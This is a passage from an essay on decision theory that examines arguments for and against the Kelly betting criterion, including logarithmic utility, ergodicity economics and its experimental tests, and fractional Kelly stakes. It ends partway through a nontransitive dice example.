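The weak point of this defence is that Thorp states both goals as limits. After any finite number of bets, the Kelly bettor is only probably ahead, and Samuelson can ask how much the remaining chance of being far behind should count. Thorp saw the gap and called for more work on how fast that chance shrinks. But even if we knew its size, we would still have to decide how much it matters. A utility function would settle this, as would a goal such as "be ahead after 100 periods with a probability of at least 95%", but the goal of being ahead in the long run doesn't.

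### SimonM and Demski

The dispute resurfaced in 2021 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality. The user SimonM argued that Kelly betting isn't just about logarithmic utility and that the repetition of bets is what matters. Abram Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, replied that nearly every good argument for the Kelly formula depends on logarithmic utility at some point.

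Demski first considers the simplest version of the argument from repetition, that maximizing expected money makes sense for a single bet but not for a long series. This is a mistake, because someone who maximizes expected money should stake everything on every bet, however many there are. If that seems crazy over many bets, Demski says, the problem is valuing money linearly, which is also a problem in a single bet.

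A better argument is that Kelly betting does best in the typical case. Demski imagines starting with $100 and betting on 100 tosses of a fair coin that pays back three times the stake on heads. The Kelly stake is a quarter of one's wealth. Someone who stakes half doubles her money on heads and halves it on tails, so with exactly 50 heads she ends with $100. But 51 heads would give her $400 and 49 would give her $25, an average of $212.50. The share of heads approaches one half over many tosses, but a difference of a toss or two still has a large effect on wealth, so a plan made for exactly 50 heads isn't necessarily a good one.

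One can replace the most likely case with the median or another fixed quantile, such as the 2nd percentile, which wealth has a 98% chance of exceeding. Over a long enough series of bets, these also favour stakes close to Kelly's. Demski thinks they are terrible principles in general. The median ignores how bad the worse half of the outcomes is, and someone who looks only at the 2nd percentile has no preference between her options if there is a 10% chance of disaster whatever she does. If we would reject such a principle everywhere else, it is unclear why we should trust it here.

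This is a strong objection to maximizing any one quantile, but Demski adds in a footnote that maximizing all of them at once would be "actually pretty good". Such a strategy would stochastically dominate every other strategy. In general no strategy does this, but Kelly betting comes closer as the number of bets grows, because the best constant stake for each fixed quantile approaches the Kelly stake. This doesn't persuade Harriet, because the quantile she worries about changes with the number of periods. With 100 periods she worries about outcomes at the one-in-a-billion level, and with more periods she worries about even rarer ones.

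The physicist Ole Peters holds that using the growth rate is justified because one can average it over time. Demski also considers this argument and finds the choice of what to average ad hoc.

### Deciding one bet at a time

Demski had hoped to support Kelly betting in a different way, using the fact that future opportunities can change the value of money now. Suppose someone needs $5 for a bus and cares about nothing else. Without any bets, $2.50 is worthless to her. If a stranger offers her double or nothing on a fair coin, $2.50 becomes worth half as much as $5, because it gives her an even chance of catching the bus. Her utility for money before the bet, assuming she will bet well, is called her derived utility. If a long series of future bets pushed almost everyone's derived utility towards the logarithm, almost everyone with such bets ahead would have reason to bet Kelly now, whatever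 they wanted the money for.

A 1968 result by the economist Jan Mossin rules this out. For independent bets, power utilities and the logarithm are "myopic", meaning that the investor can treat each decision as if it were her last. Harriet's derived utility before a thousand bets is the same as her final utility, apart from scale, so it never gets closer to Dick's. Samuelson's counterexample uses the same equation. Demski calls the result "really surprising" and gives up the argument, though he leaves open that it might be repaired for a narrower class of realistic utility functions.

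*The Myopic Property in Decision Models* generalizes Mossin's result and finds that only logarithmic utility is myopic if returns are correlated over time, so that a good year makes another good year more likely. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each bet adds its own term to the total, however the bets are related. The Kelly bettor therefore doesn't need to know what opportunities will come later, which makes her rule much easier to follow than Harriet's. This is convenient for people who already want what Kelly betting delivers, but it gives others little reason to want it.

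SimonM had pointed out that Kelly betting does well in competition, and had written that no other strategy can beat it more than half the time. Demski concedes that this argument doesn't need logarithmic utility, and that people like being the richest person they know, which could reasonably affect how they bet. SimonM's claim that no strategy beats Kelly more than half the time holds only in Bell and Cover's modified game, but Demski's concession doesn't depend on the exact theorem. Demski accepts that a person can have the goal of finishing ahead of others and can choose a betting rule because it serves that goal.

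Demski ends up thinking that Kelly betting is optimal only in a "peculiar non-Bayesian sense". He still considers it a decent rule of thumb, because there is separate evidence that people's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of their income.

### Whether choosing growth means choosing a utility function

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026), another LessWrong post, considers an even-money bet with a three-in-four chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is half of one's wealth. It argues that most young professionals should stake more, because logarithmic utility treats bankruptcy as infinitely bad, but they would still have their future earnings. If those earnings are worth 20% of current wealth, counting them raises the stake to 60% of current wealth. If they are worth more than current wealth, one should stake everything one has now.

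This point is mainly about what to count as wealth. One commenter proposes adding expected earnings to current wealth and applying the Kelly rule to the total, and the author replies that the two approaches are nearly equivalent. The point also fits Thorp's view that institutions and rich families should use the rule, since they have little to earn compared with what they own.

In the comments below the post, one reader objects that Kelly betting maximizes long-run growth whatever one's utility function is. The author answers that growth rate is only one of infinitely many measures, and that choosing the measure that leads to Kelly "is equivalent to declaring you have log utility". Anyone who compares results by their ratios will maximize the logarithm, so choosing that comparison already assumes the conclusion.

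A bettor who wants the highest *expected* growth rate maximizes the expectation of a logarithm by definition. Her expected growth rate over n bets is her expected log wealth after those bets divided by n, minus a constant.

But he is wrong about Thorp's goal of almost surely being ahead. Being ahead means having more dollars, and whoever has more dollars is also ahead on the square root of dollars or any other increasing scale. The goal doesn't involve ratios. Logarithms come into the proof because wealth multiplies and the law of large numbers applies to sums. The goal does rest on the value judgment that outcomes can be ignored if their probability goes to zero, however bad they are. That judgment isn't a utility function, though one can reasonably reject it, as Harriet does.

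Logarithmic utility also commits a person to far more than a way of sizing repeated bets. The author considers a choice between being left with $10,000 for certain and flipping a coin to be left with either $100 or $1 million. Someone with logarithmic utility must be indifferent, since $10,000 is the geometric mean of $100 and $1 million. The author thinks anyone with a safety net and good earnings ahead should obviously prefer the flip. A person who adopted Kelly betting for a long series of bets can agree, because what she wants from the series doesn't determine how she should make this one choice.

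If she instead used the Kelly stake for every possible bet, including one-off bets, and her other preferences satisfied the axioms, then by Thorp's theorem the logarithm would be the only smooth, risk-averse utility function that fitted her. But we would have inferred that function from her stakes, as a summary of her choices. Her reason for making them could still be that she wants to get ahead and stay ahead.

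### Preferences about the infinite future

David Luenberger (1993), in *A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems*, derived the expected logarithm without assuming a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function or the axioms behind one. He begins with an investor who ranks infinite, deterministic sequences of wealth, with one figure for each period. Her preferences depend only on the "tail" of a sequence, so changing the figures for any finite number of periods does not affect her ranking.

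If returns are independent, any event that depends only on the tail of the sequence of returns has probability zero or one. For example, the average growth rate from repeated Kelly bets on the 60% coin converges to about 2% with probability one. So each betting policy almost surely produces a sequence with one particular value to her, and she can rank policies by that value. This is why Ziemba calls the result an "almost sure criterion". She doesn't have to weigh good outcomes against bad ones by their probabilities, because outcomes of any other value have probability zero, so she doesn't need axioms about mixing lotteries, such as the independence axiom.

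Luenberger shows that if an investor's utility is the limit of some function of wealth and time, then under suitable conditions it must depend only on the expected logarithm of one period's return, whatever the function's form. Miller (1975), in *Optimal Portfolio Decision Making Where the Horizon is Infinite*, had already shown that maximizing the expected logarithm is optimal when utility depends only on the tail of the wealth sequence.

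Luenberger also allows "compound" utilities, which depend on how log wealth moves around its trend, and therefore on the variance of log returns as well as their mean. Variance can matter even to someone who cares only about what happens almost surely, because log wealth never stops swinging around its trend, and the variance almost surely determines the long-run size of the largest swings. Staking 10% on the 60% coin instead of 20% keeps about three quarters of the growth and halves the standard deviation. An investor with compound utility could therefore prefer the smaller stake, so tail preferences don't always lead to full Kelly.

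This answers a technical objection that Robert Merton and Samuelson raised in 1974. They pointed out that the limit of expected utility, as the horizon goes to infinity, isn't the expected utility of anything. Luenberger's investor never takes that limit, because she has preferences about the whole sequence, not about wealth at some final date.

Tail preferences, though, ignore everything that happens within a finite lifetime. An investor who values only the limiting growth rate would not mind keeping her money in cash for the first million years. Nobody saving for retirement has such preferences. Luenberger's result is good evidence that a preference for growth can be orderly without the standard axioms, but it does little to show that any particular person should have one.

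In a passage that Ziemba quotes, Markowitz notes that if portfolio P has a higher expected log return than portfolio Q, then with probability one "there comes a time such that forever after" the investor in P is richer than the investor in Q. Markowitz thought that this surely entitles us to say that P does better in the long run, but that it doesn't follow that an investor with a finite life and imminent consumption needs should choose P. That time varies from run to run, and there is no date by which it is certain to have come.

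He also pointed out that Samuelson's examples work because they hold the utility function for *final wealth* fixed as the game gets longer. If we instead hold fixed the utility function for the *growth rate achieved*, the Kelly rule is asymptotically optimal. The growth rate converges to its expected value, so a person who prefers more growth to less will want that value to be as high as possible, whether she is cautious or bold about growth. She has a utility function for final wealth at each game length, but that function changes with the length unless her utility is linear in growth.

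### Which comes first

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* argues that the only sensible method is to start with one's utility function and derive the betting policy from it. A commenter says that Kelly betting gives the best chance of having the most money to spare for later opportunities, and the author replies that staking everything on his game gives a 75% chance of having the most money one could possibly have. The reply is fair, because words like "most" and "fastest" have to be made exact before they can favour any rule. But Breiman's theorems make them exact without a utility function.

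Starting from the utility function also assumes that people know what theirs is. Thorp asked how many writers on utility had worked out their own. SimonM said he had no real sense of his, but knew he wanted to be able to repeat his actions without risking ruin. Demski at first took this for "waffling and excuses", but on reflection agreed with it entirely. His own best argument for Kelly also starts from judgments about behavior. We find it sane to bet as Kelly recommends and mad to bet like someone who maximizes expected money, so we conclude that our utility must be closer to logarithmic than to linear.

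That inference is reasonable, but it derives logarithmic utility from our approval of the Kelly rule, so logarithmic utility can't also justify that approval. The evidence about income and well-being is independent of our approval, but while it may show how much better off a person is with more money, it doesn't show that she should rank gambles by averaging how well off she would be, which is the claim Thorp's side disputes.

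Others have started from a goal and derived a utility function from it. In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) consider a gambler who wants the best chance of reaching a target growth rate in a finite number of bets. To a good approximation, her best bets are those of someone with power or logarithmic utility, with a degree of risk aversion that depends on her target and the odds. Eden and colleagues cite a similar long-run result by Michael Stutzer for an investor who wants to minimize the probability of underperforming. Arcos and colleagues present their work as resolving the tension between Kelly and Samuelson, and it does show that the two approaches can recommend the same bets. But this gambler's risk aversion follows from her goal and would change if the odds did.

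Samuelson takes a person's tastes for risk as given and considers any goal that conflicts with them the wrong goal for her. Thorp thinks she can adopt a goal first and let it determine how much risk she takes. If he is right, a critic of her bets has to show that they serve her goal badly, not just that they don't maximize the expectation of some utility function.

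## Maximizing growth when gains add up and when they multiply

Ole Peters and his colleagues share Thorp's view that the goal comes first, and in their programme, ergodicity economics, that goal is always to make wealth grow as fast as possible over time. This leads to the Kelly rule when gains multiply and to maximizing expected money when gains add up. Someone pursuing this goal may therefore accept a gamble when gains add up but reject the same gamble when they multiply.

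### Averages over time and across possible worlds

An ensemble average covers many copies of a situation at one moment. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) describes the copies as non-interacting and sometimes called parallel universes. As the number of copies grows, their average approaches the expected value. A time average follows a single copy through many rounds. Peters calls a quantity ergodic if the two averages agree, so that its expected value stays constant and its time average converges to that value with probability one.

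Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, think a person should consider an expected value only if she belongs to a large group that pools its winnings, or if the quantity is ergodic, meaning that its expected value equals the average she will experience over a long time. They propose defining rationality as maximizing the growth of wealth over time.

Their standard example is a fair coin flip that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. Suppose we average the wealth of N people after T rounds. If we let N go to infinity first, the average grows by 5% a round. If we fix N and let T go to infinity, the average shrinks by about 5% a round, because all N players lose money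 in the long run. After 100 rounds, more than half of expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, whose probability is below 1 in 60,000.

### One coin, two games

Suppose someone has 1,000 and can bet on a fair coin toss that will leave her with either 1,500 or 600. Peters and Gell-Mann hold that we can't say whether she should accept until we know how the gamble repeats.

If each round adds a fixed sum D, her wealth after T rounds is

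W_T = W₀ + D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T.

By the law of large numbers, her average gain per round approaches the expected value of D, which is (500 − 400)/2, or 50. She therefore maximizes growth by maximizing expected money.

If each round instead multiplies her wealth by a factor R, her gain in money per round no longer settles down, because its size depends on how much she already has. Her average change in log wealth does settle down, approaching the expected value of log R, as in the derivation of the Kelly stake. Here that value is ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.053.

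| | Rounds add 500 or subtract 400 | Rounds add 50% or subtract 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after one round | 1,500 or 600 | 1,500 or 600 |
| Long-run growth per round | +50 | −5% |
| Wealth after 100 rounds with 50 heads | 6,000 | 5 |
| Mean wealth after 100 rounds | 6,000 | 131,500 |
| Chance of being ahead after 100 rounds | 86% | 14% |

So she accepts the coin if rounds add and refuses it if they multiply. If u is her utility for wealth after the next round, accepting requires

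½ u(1,500) + ½ u(600) > u(1,000),

and refusing requires the opposite. No choice of numbers for u can satisfy both.

This conflict arises only when both games are considered together. The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, points out that a person with logarithmic utility would turn down Peters's multiplicative bets anyway. She would also refuse the additive coin at a wealth of 1,000, accepting it only if she had more than 2,000. Someone with linear utility would accept both. The multiplicative coin alone is therefore an objection to maximizing expected money, which few economists recommend, not to maximizing expected utility.

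In the additive game, three tails at the start would leave her 200 in debt, and she has a roughly even chance of falling below zero at some point. The growth rate of 50 a round assumes that she can borrow and keep playing. Peters and Gell-Mann call additive repetition very unrealistic except for small stakes, because it gives a millionaire and a penniless person the same chance of gaining $10,000. *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024) suggests that wages may be additive, and proposes simulations of additive processes with a critical lower bound. If falling below zero ended the game, a growth maximizer with 1,000 might have good reason to refuse the additive coin too.

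### Looking beyond the next round

Someone who expects to play many rounds has little reason to care about her wealth after the next round. Perhaps a single utility function for *final* wealth would fit both choices.

A single utility function can match the growth rule's choices if she has to commit in advance to 100 rounds or none, because the two games then give her very different lotteries over final wealth. With the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−w/5,000), keeping her 1,000 has a utility of 0.18, the additive game has an expected utility of 0.55, and the multiplicative game has an expected utility of 0.09. She therefore accepts the additive game and refuses the multiplicative one, as the growth rule recommends.

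This fails if she decides round by round and follows the growth rule to the end. Suppose she reaches the last round of either game with 1,000. Both games offer her a final wealth of 1,500 or 600, but under the growth rule she must accept the gamble in one game and refuse it in the other. Giving utilities to whole paths of wealth doesn't help, because if she has sat out every earlier round, her wealth has been 1,000 throughout in both games, and the last round offers the same paths.

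If the game never ends and she keeps accepting the additive coin, her wealth will almost surely rise above 1,000 for good at some point. With the multiplicative coin, it will almost surely fall below 1,000 for good. We can give a utility of 1 to every path of the first kind, 0 to every path of the second kind and ½ to keeping 1,000 forever. This function fits both choices but, like Luenberger's tail preferences, ignores everything that happens in a finite lifetime.

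In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026), Peters and Adamou state the growth maximizer's goal in a similar way. She should choose the process that, given enough time, will leave her richer than any alternative would, with probability arbitrarily close to one. For a wide class of processes, they find an increasing function of wealth, the "ergodicity transformation", whose rate of change is ergodic. She achieves her goal by maximizing the function's expected change. The function is wealth itself when gains add and its logarithm when they multiply. They also show that any utility function with a twice-differentiable inverse is the right one for growth under some process, including a function that makes her seek risk.

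In any one of these settings, she looks exactly like someone who maximizes expected utility. Her apparent utility function changes with the setting, although her goal stays the same.

Peters and Adamou overstate their case when they write that anyone who maximizes the expectation of a different function is guaranteed to lose utility over time. This is true of someone with linear utility who keeps accepting the multiplicative coin. But the wealth of Harriet, Samuelson's cautious investor, grows by 18% a period in a typical run, though more slowly than a Kelly investor's.

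### The Copenhagen experiments

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people's attitudes to risk change in this way. They gave 18 people in Copenhagen 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) on each of two days. On one day, each image on a screen added a fixed sum to the subject's money or subtracted one. On the other, each image multiplied the money by a factor between about a half and two. Subjects first watched the effects of nine images over more than 300 trials. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each a fair coin flip between two images. They didn't see the results, and at the end of each day the experimenters applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to their money.

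Meder and colleagues estimated each person's risk aversion from their choices, with 0 corresponding to linear utility and 1 to logarithmic utility. A growth maximizer should score 0 when gains add and 1 when they multiply, while someone with a stable utility function of this kind should score the same in both cases. Risk aversion was higher for every subject when gains multiplied, by an average of 1.001 (95% credible interval 0.83 to 1.17). The most likely values were about 0.15 when gains added and 1.15 when they multiplied.

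The raw choices fit the theory less well. In 25 trials of each session, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. When gains multiplied, subjects chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time, as predicted. When gains added, they chose it 49% of the time, although a growth maximizer would never do so. This is good evidence that the setting affected their choices, but weaker evidence that they maximized growth in both settings.

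The experiment was also small and artificial. Subjects couldn't lose their own money and could take home at most 2,000 kroner a day. Meder and colleagues claim only that at least some people can behave this way under certain laboratory conditions.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticized an early version of the study in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*. They argued that a sequence of multiplications is harder to assess than one of additions, so subjects would have been less sure of their chances in the multiplicative session. People tend to dislike gambles with unclear odds, which could explain the extra caution without any change in utility. They also objected that Meder and colleagues applied expected utility to each choice separately, even though subjects received only the final payout.

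A second team, in Brussels, found the effect only in some participants. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, compared people who had to choose quickly with people who could take their time. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *The Brussels experiment*, everyone played an additive and a multiplicative game for ten minutes each, in random order. The two groups behaved alike in the additive game, but in the multiplicative one the group under time pressure consistently chose safer gambles, so the effect doesn't seem to come from careful calculation.

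The strongest evidence comes from a preregistered replication of the Copenhagen study by a team that includes Peters. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) recruited 68 people and analysed 58 after exclusions. They showed each person's balance, updated it after every choice and made the payout proportional to the final balance, so subjects no longer had to guess how they were doing. All 58 were more risk averse when gains multiplied than when they added up. The group estimates of risk aversion were 0.10 for the additive session and 1.06 for the multiplicative one. People who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44), so personality still mattered, though much less than the setting.

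This makes it hard to argue that the first result was a fluke. But Skjold and colleagues compare growth maximization with a narrow version of expected utility, in which people apply one utility function to each choice as if the game ended there. Someone with logarithmic utility for her *final* balance would also take more risk when gains add. In the multiplicative session, she can treat every choice as her last, by Mossin's result. In the additive session, she can expect to gain more money in later rounds, so losing 400 now matters less.

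This might not reduce her risk aversion to 0, and she should become more cautious as the additive session nears its end. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift in both halves of the session, which is some evidence against this explanation, though most choices in the second half were still followed by many rounds. A comparison with people who plan for their final balance would be a fairer test of expected utility.

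### Choosing what to average and what to repeat

Even if people do maximize growth, it doesn't follow that they should. Wealth can grow without limit, so it has no stable time average. Peters instead averages the ratio of wealth from one round to the next, a choice Demski calls ad hoc in *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility*. He thinks it looks suspiciously close to "just taking a logarithm without any justification", and would be more impressed by a proof that there is only one correct thing to maximize.

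*A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly*, a reply to Demski's post, offers another version of time averaging. The result depends on the order in which the two limits are taken, and its author notes that the opposite order leads to staking everything.

Peters and Adamou's criterion answers much of Demski's objection. Like Thorp, they start with the goal of eventually having more money, and they use the ergodicity transformation only to find out which process achieves it. But their goal, like Thorp's, depends on the value judgment that outcomes of vanishing probability can be ignored, and time averages don't require anyone to accept that judgment.

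Deciding what should count as repeating a gamble is harder. If a stranger offers the person with 1,000 a single toss for 1,500 or 600, she can't tell from the offer whether to imagine further rounds that add or multiply. Peters and Gell-Mann reply that hardly any gamble is a one-off, because its result affects what we can do afterwards. If we lose our house, we can't bet it again. The only true one-off they can think of is a bet after which the player dies, and they say their methods aren't meant for such cases.

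They are right that gambles have consequences, but a gamble can affect the rest of someone's life without ever being repeated. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, mention a person who can keep a stable job or leave it for a start-up that may pay very well or not at all. She will probably make this choice only a few times. To apply the growth rule, she has to choose a model of how her income and savings would develop over an endless future. She has more than two options, because Price and Connaughton also construct a family of processes between the additive and the multiplicative, each with its own transformation.

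In the comments on his post, Demski compares this to a familiar problem for frequentists, who define an event's probability as its frequency in a long series and so have to say which series it belongs to. He still admires Peters for developing "a real Frequentist alternative to Bayesian decision theory". An expected-utility maximizer avoids the problem because she can represent her life as a tree of possibilities in which every branch ends in death. She needs a probability and a utility for each branch, but she doesn't need to imagine any repetitions.

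### The economists' objections

Peters argues in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that expected utility theory indiscriminately assumes ergodicity. He objects that a person lives through only one of the possible outcomes and never receives their average. Doctor and colleagues reply that the theory never required anyone to receive the average. This seems right, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't involve time or parallel worlds. If growth maximizers are rational, it must be because rationality permits breaking the axioms, and the lack of ergodicity doesn't show that by itself.

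Doctor and colleagues also give a counterexample to the growth rule. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, so she will certainly end with a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. This gives her a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, so almost everyone would choose B. Yet A has the higher expected growth rate. In base-10 logarithms, A loses 3 per round, while B loses an expected 19, because the rare disaster subtracts 20 (0.0001 × 200,000) and the usual success adds only about 1.

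Peters could reply that his criterion concerns the long run, in which the disaster is almost certain and B is worse. But then the growth rule does not apply to a choice over three rounds, and we need another principle to decide how many rounds are enough. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which also favours A. A defender of expected utility can respond by choosing a different utility function, such as one with a lower limit, but a growth maximizer has no such freedom.

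*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda 2023) compares growth maximization with expected-utility maximization on a standard investment problem. An investor divides her money between a safe asset with return r and a stock whose log price follows a random walk, with expected return μ and volatility σ. The growth-maximizing share in stock is (μ − r)/σ². For an investor with power utility, the best share is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures her risk aversion and γ = 1 gives logarithmic utility. If the stock returns 7% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, the growth maximizer puts 125% of her wealth in stock, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with γ = 2 puts 62.5% of her wealth in stock.

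Toda grants that economists can't refute growth maximization just by showing that it fits only logarithmic utility, since this won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility. He objects instead that the programme makes too few testable predictions to count as science. That objection looks weaker now, because Peters and Adamou predict that a change in how wealth grows will change people's apparent utility functions, and Skjold and colleagues have tested this prediction with numbers fixed in advance.

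Toda's other example is more damaging. An investor lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income, and has to decide in each period how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Standard economic theory can solve this problem once we specify her preferences, her income and the returns. Toda asks what growth maximization would imply. Taken literally, it implies that she should spend as little as possible, since every purchase leaves her with less money to grow. Doctor and colleagues likewise point out that people want to avoid large temporary drops in income and to spend more while they are raising children. An investor can sensibly want her savings to grow quickly, but she also has to decide what they are for and when to stop saving.

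## Reasonable goals that no single utility function captures

The growth maximizer's choices fail to fit a single utility function only when she faces two kinds of game. Other sensible goals lead to choices that no single utility function fits, even within one kind of choice. We can't identify these goals from how people state them, because some goals that never mention utility are equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

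### Reaching a target

A student needs $5,000 for tuition and cares about nothing else, so she ranks lotteries by their chance of paying at least that much. If we assign a utility of 1 to every outcome of $5,000 or more and 0 to everything below, a lottery's expected utility equals that chance. She satisfies all four axioms, even though her preference for a 10% chance of $5,000 over a sure $4,999 looks reckless.

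People often don't know exactly how much they will need. Suppose the student thinks tuition could be anything from $4,000 to $6,000, and write U(x) for the probability that a sum x will cover it. If tuition doesn't depend on how her lottery turns out, the chance that the lottery pays enough is

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) · U(x),

where X is what the lottery pays and T is the target. This is an expected utility with U as the utility function. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, point out that the translation also works in reverse. Over a limited range of money, we can rescale any continuous, increasing utility function to run from 0 to 1, and it is then the cumulative distribution of some random target. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove the same for Leonard Savage's axioms, which apply when the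 agent supplies her own probabilities. No set of choices that satisfies the axioms can reveal whether she is maximizing expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

Someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth between $1,000 and $1 million behaves as if her target were equally likely to lie between $1,000 and $10,000, between $10,000 and $100,000, or between $100,000 and $1 million. She is cautious because she thinks a modest sum may well be enough. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest several things the target might be in real life, including an imperfectly known survival level, but admit that they find none of these fully convincing.

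The translation works only if the target is independent of the lottery. Suppose a saver wants to beat inflation, which is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Fund A returns 4% when inflation is low and 12% when it is high, while fund B does the opposite. Fund A always beats inflation, but fund B only half the time. Yet both give an even chance of 4% or 12%, so they are the same lottery over returns, and no utility function for returns can favour A. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (2006), Castagnoli and LiCalzi treat expected utility as the special case of benchmarking in which the option and the benchmark are independent. Bordley and LiCalzi handle inflation by subtracting it from returns. This redescription of the outcomes is reasonable, since the saver cares about what her money will buy.

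### Half the Kelly stake

On an even-money bet that she wins with probability p, the half-Kelly gambler stakes a fraction (2p − 1)/2 of her wealth. If she is certain to win, she stakes half. With $1,000 she ends up with $1,500, when she could have had $2,000 without any risk. To maximize any utility function that increases with wealth, she would have to stake everything, so this one bet is enough to prove Kadane's theorem for all such functions.

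Nobody offers sure wins at even money, so perhaps some function fits all the bets she will actually meet. Three ordinary bets show that no smooth function does. Write u′(w) for marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with money at wealth w. At the best stake, staking one more dollar must gain as much expected utility as it loses, so p times marginal utility after a win equals 1 − p times marginal utility after a loss. Now consider her half-Kelly stakes:

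- With $1,250 and a 70% chance of winning, she stakes 20% and ends with $1,500 or $1,000. This requires u′(1,000)/u′(1,500) = 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.
- With $1,875 and the same chance, she ends with $2,250 or $1,500, so u′(1,500)/u′(2,250) is also 7/3.
- With $1,625 and a chance of 23/26, or about 88%, she stakes $625 and ends with $2,250 or $1,000. This requires u′(1,000)/u′(2,250) = 23/3, or about 7.7.

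Multiplying the first two ratios gives 49/9, or about 5.4, but the last bet implies 7.7 for the same ratio. Full Kelly stakes pass this kind of test because marginal utility under the logarithm is 1/w, so the ratios always multiply correctly.

The mismatch between fractional Kelly betting and expected utility is tiny when the gambler's edge is small. *Partial-Kelly Strategies and Expected Utility* recommends approximating a fractional Kelly rule by a power utility whose risk aversion is one divided by the fraction. For half-Kelly, this is −1/w, the utility function of Samuelson's cautious investor Harriet. On a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the half-Kelly gambler stakes 10% of her wealth and Harriet stakes 10.1%. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, they stake 40% and 50% respectively. The match is exact in the standard model of continuous trading, as *Portfolio Selection under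 Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) notes. In that model, an investor can adjust her holdings at every instant, so she never faces a single large bet with a large edge.

She might answer that she never wanted to maximize expected utility. She wanted growth without frightening swings, and we can test her rule against that goal directly. Hakobyan and Lototsky derive smaller stakes from the variance of growth. Their bettor maximizes

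g(f) − γ v(f),

where g is expected growth at stake f, v is the variance of growth and γ measures how much she dislikes variance. For any positive γ, her best stake is below Kelly's. With a 75% coin and γ = 1, it is about 20% of wealth instead of 50%. This lowers expected growth from 0.13 to 0.08 per bet, but cuts the variance from about 0.22 to 0.03.

Every stake below Kelly's is best for some γ, so on any one bet we can find a γ that gives half-Kelly. But γ is supposed to describe the bettor, and no single value gives half-Kelly on every bet. With γ = ½, the stakes on even-money bets are:

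| Chance of winning | Kelly | Half-Kelly | Utility −1/w | Growth minus half its variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 56.8% |
| 99% | 98% | 49% | 81.7% | 91.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns rest on very different reasoning, but they depart from half-Kelly in the same direction. A large stake becomes less risky as a win becomes more certain, yet the half-Kelly gambler still bets only half the Kelly stake. At 99%, her expected growth is 0.39 per bet, compared with 0.57 for Harriet. Her rule therefore serves her own goal poorly on bets with a large edge, which gives her a reason to change it that doesn't depend on the axioms. At 60%, the same argument would change her stake by at most a fifth of a percentage point, which hardly matters.

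### Doubt about the odds

Gamblers often defend fractional Kelly by saying that they don't know their true chance of winning. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a LessWrong post, presents an argument of this kind from the statisticians Rose Baker and Ian McHale. Suppose the true chance is always 60%, but a gambler estimates it at 50% half the time and 70% the other half. If she bets full Kelly, she stakes nothing when her estimate is 50% and 40% of her money when it is 70%, and her average growth is slightly negative. Betting too much lowers her growth more than betting too little, so she does better if she halves her stakes. She then bets either nothing or 20%, and her growth averages 0.010 per bet.

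Demski objects in the comments that a Bayesian should already have allowed for her uncertainty when she settled on a probability. Suppose she thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 50% or 70%, and considers both equally likely. Her expected growth from the next toss is then 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f), the same as if she knew the chance was 60%, so her best stake is still 20%. The gambler in the first example does badly because her estimates are too extreme. When she says 70%, she wins only 60% of the time, and she could correct for this if she kept a record.

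The post also suggests that the bettor average her own estimate with the market's. Even-money odds imply a 50% chance, so if she trusts the market as much as herself, an estimate of 60% becomes 55%, and one of 90% becomes 70%. The Kelly stakes on these averages are 10% and 40%, half the stakes for her original estimates. The sure win is no longer a counterexample either, because she now gives it only a 75% chance. But as Demski points out, she is then betting full Kelly on her final probability, so logarithmic utility fits her bets.

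This argument justifies what some people who think of themselves as half-Kelly bettors do. It doesn't justify halving the stake on a coin whose bias the bettor knows, or always betting the same fraction of the Kelly stake. A bettor who knows much more than the market should shift her estimate less towards the market's, and the post's author agrees that the argument implies a fraction that varies with the bettor's uncertainty.

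### Beating the alternative

In his 1963 essay about his lunch colleague, Samuelson examined another rule, choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. This rule fits the colleague's wish to accept a hundred bets, since he would almost certainly come out ahead. But it would also require him to accept two bets, which he refused, and to risk a million dollars for a 51% chance of winning a million.

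Samuelson's "fatal objection" was that such preferences can go in a circle. Thorp gives a simple illustration with three dice:

- X has a 3 on every face.
- Y has four 4s and two 1s.
- Z has two 5s and four 2s.

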